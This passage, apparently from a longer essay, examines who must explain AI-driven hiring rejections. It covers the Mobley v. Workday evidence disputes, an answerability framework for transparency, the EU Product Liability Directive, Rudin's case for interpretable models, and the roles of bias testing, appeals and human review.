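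On 10 November Workday asked Lin to prevent applicants from suing it as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the proposed classes could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer turns on and configures Workday's AI features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features ever scored them. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday acted as an employer's agent.

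### Who has the evidence

The parties in *Mobley* have spent much of the case arguing over who has to hand over evidence. The applicants asked for the data on group membership that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the magistrate judge accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

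They also asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the magistrate judge refused both requests in May 2026. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet".

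Workday did not have the right to hand over the applicant data, because its contract leaves ownership of that data with its customers, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). But some of the outside companies that the applicants' lawyers had subpoenaed said the lawyers should get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to work it out.

An applicant may not know whom to ask. The lawyers had proposed letting people choose the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday called this unfair to its customers, HR Dive reported in August 2025, and the court instead let it give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled the AI features.

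Making vendors liable for discrimination gives them a reason to test their products, but a lawsuit can also give them a reason to keep the results private. Maatman and colleagues, writing on a law firm's blog, advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. If a vendor did the same, a deployer could truthfully record that the vendor says it tests for bias but have no way of learning what the tests found. The court will decide whether Workday's tools discriminated, but even if Mobley wins, he may never learn why any particular employer turned him down.

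### Dividing the duty by question

The bank and the vendor each know things the other does not, so it makes sense to ask each only what it can answer. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, give this idea a formal basis. They call a system transparent to someone to the degree that its structure provides answers to the questions that person legitimately has, given their rights and responsibilities. An applicant, a recruiter and an official who hears appeals have different questions, so the same system can be transparent to one and opaque to another.

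They model a decision as a network. Its nodes hold information, such as a CV or a score, and its links are the steps that turn one piece of information into another. A question is a set of possible answers, and the network settles it if only one answer fits. For example, the bank's network settles "Did anyone read my CV?" for an applicant who scored below 70. The answer is no, because no link runs from a CV with that score to a recruiter. The network doesn't settle "Did my employment gap lower my score?" because it has only one link from the CV to the score, and both yes and no fit that link.

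Asking the model for its reasons does not add the structure needed to settle the second question. Brännström and colleagues warn that explanation methods produce approximations at best when the system cannot support the question being asked. If the bank had the model extract facts and then applied a written rule to them, anyone could settle the question by checking whether the rule used the gap.

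To develop the framework, Brännström and colleagues assessed a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They list example questions for each role, and the table applies six of them, slightly shortened, to the applicant who scored 64.

| Question | Who can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| At what step was I eliminated? | The bank, from its log |
| What criteria was I assessed against? | The bank, for the criteria it sent; nobody knows which ones the model applied |
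| How did those criteria affect my outcome? | Nobody in full; the bank or the vendor could find part of the answer by testing |
| What would have changed my result? | The bank, by testing, until the vendor retires the snapshot; afterwards only the vendor |
| What happened in my assessment? | The bank, for the request and reply; the vendor, for the filters and the hidden reasoning |
| Was the designed procedure followed? | The bank, for its own software; the vendor, for the model that served the request |

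Dividing the duty this way matches what each party knows, and it doesn't require anyone to invent an answer to the third question. But an applicant should not have to work out the division. The dispute over Workday's applicant data shows how each party can send people to the other. Longer supply chains make the division harder to work out. If the bank reached the model through a cloud company, that company would hold some of the answers, and the bank might not know which. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who else contributes to its system.

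Under the GDPR, two organisations that are joint controllers must agree which of them handles which duties, but people can exercise their rights against either one. A similar rule for AI decisions could let the applicant put every question to the bank and require the vendor to answer the bank within a fixed time. The vendor could still withhold its secrets, but the bank would have to tell the applicant which questions the vendor had refused to answer.

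The municipality's process already had gaps before it bought any AI. Recruiters and managers scored candidates on a four-grade scale without keeping a structured record, and nobody formally recorded why the selection meeting chose one candidate over another. A candidate who asked how the criteria had affected the outcome could not have got a reliable answer.

### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

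The European Union's new Product Liability Directive includes a rule for cases in which the defendant holds the evidence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm that defective products cause, even without negligence, and expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

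The directive also covers components. Suppose a company makes and sells software that uses a vendor's language model to calculate drug doses, and a patient is injured because the model misreads a prescription. The patient can claim against the software company, and also against the vendor if the model was defective, made the whole product defective, and was part of the product with the software company's authorisation or consent. Neither company can exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

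If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

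The directive also requires the court to presume the defect or its link to the injury if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult for the patient and the patient shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. A vendor therefore bears some of the legal risk of an unexplained decision, whether it is withholding the explanation or doesn't have one.

The rejected applicant cannot use any of this. The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI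 systems in a wider range of claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The existing directive does not prevent legislators from giving job applicants similar rights to evidence, so the lack of such rights reflects a political choice.

### Leaving opaque models out

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin points out that an explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because then it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

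Rudin also disputed the belief that simpler models are necessarily less accurate. Some American courts used COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes, but three rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, companies that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her term "black box" covers secret models as well as complicated ones, so it includes the Houston teacher scores.

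Under the main proposal, the bank would have to look for a simpler method before anyone applied. The way it calculates the final score, a fixed rule that adds up points for a degree, experience and a certificate, would satisfy Rudin. But her evidence concerns data that already consists of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences, and a CV is free text that must first be turned into features. If only a language model or a person can do that well, the ban does not apply to reading the CV, because no interpretable model performs equally well.

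The bank would also struggle to compare a simple rule with the language model, because it sees only the work of people it hired. The rule could look just as accurate while rejecting good candidates with unusual careers, and nobody would notice. If the bank stopped using models, a recruiter would read all 300 CVs, including that of the applicant who scored 64. But the recruiter's reasons might be no easier to check than those of the municipality's selection meeting.

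In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) share Rudin's distrust of explanations added after the fact. Unlike Rudin, they argue that regulators of medical AI should focus on whether a system is safe and effective, for instance through well-designed clinical trials, instead of requiring explanations. This works in medicine because doctors can observe what happens to patients in both groups of a trial. To learn as much, an employer would have to hire, or at least interview, some of the people its system rejected.

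### Testing, appeal and human review

Some critics think explanations are often the wrong thing to ask for. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) warned of a "transparency fallacy". They argued that most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, and that regulators may feel they have dealt with a problem once people have that right. They preferred to build protection into systems in advance, for example through impact assessments and certification.

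Debevoise is sometimes read as making this argument, but it still wants organisations to give an explanation, just not one of the model's inner workings. The firm compares decisions to illness. A doctor can diagnose and treat an infection without tracing every immune cell involved. Similarly, a person refused a mortgage needs only the main factors behind the refusal to check the facts, decide whether to appeal and improve the next application. Debevoise adds that it is not suggesting that companies should let generative AI make hiring decisions alone.

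Mobley's experience supports the case for testing. A truthful explanation of one rejection, such as "the system found your experience less relevant", would not have revealed a pattern across more than 100 applications. Detecting this kind of discrimination means comparing many applicants, which a single applicant cannot do. Workday told the court that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, applicants cannot tell from their own experience whether the AI affected them.

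Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained does not include age, and that their expert therefore did not analyse it. A bank can partly avoid the problem by swapping names on CVs, but it can't change an applicant's apparent age without rewriting much of the career history. Testing protects applicants only if someone acts on the results and someone outside the company can see them. The test results in *Mobley* are privileged, so neither the applicants nor Workday's customers can use them.

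Appeals help an individual faster. If the applicant asks the bank to look again, a recruiter can read the CV and offer an interview that afternoon, without anyone knowing why the model returned 64. The recruiter should read the CV before seeing the score, since knowing the score may lead them to repeat the model's decision. But applicants need a reason to appeal. Those who receive a standard rejection email will probably assume that other candidates were better, unless they are told that no recruiter read the CV and that closing a 14-month gap changed most of the scores, which would give them good grounds for complaint. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice also tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision.

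The bank does not offer this to everyone because of the time it would take. Reading 210 rejected CVs at five minutes each would take a recruiter 17.5 hours, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If one in ten rejected applicants appealed, the recruiter would need less than two hours, but many of the people the model had misjudged would not appeal. The bank could instead have a recruiter read every CV that scored between 60 and 69 and a random sample of those below 60. The applicant who scored 64 would then have their CV read without having to ask, and the bank would find out how often its model rejects people whom its recruiters would have interviewed.
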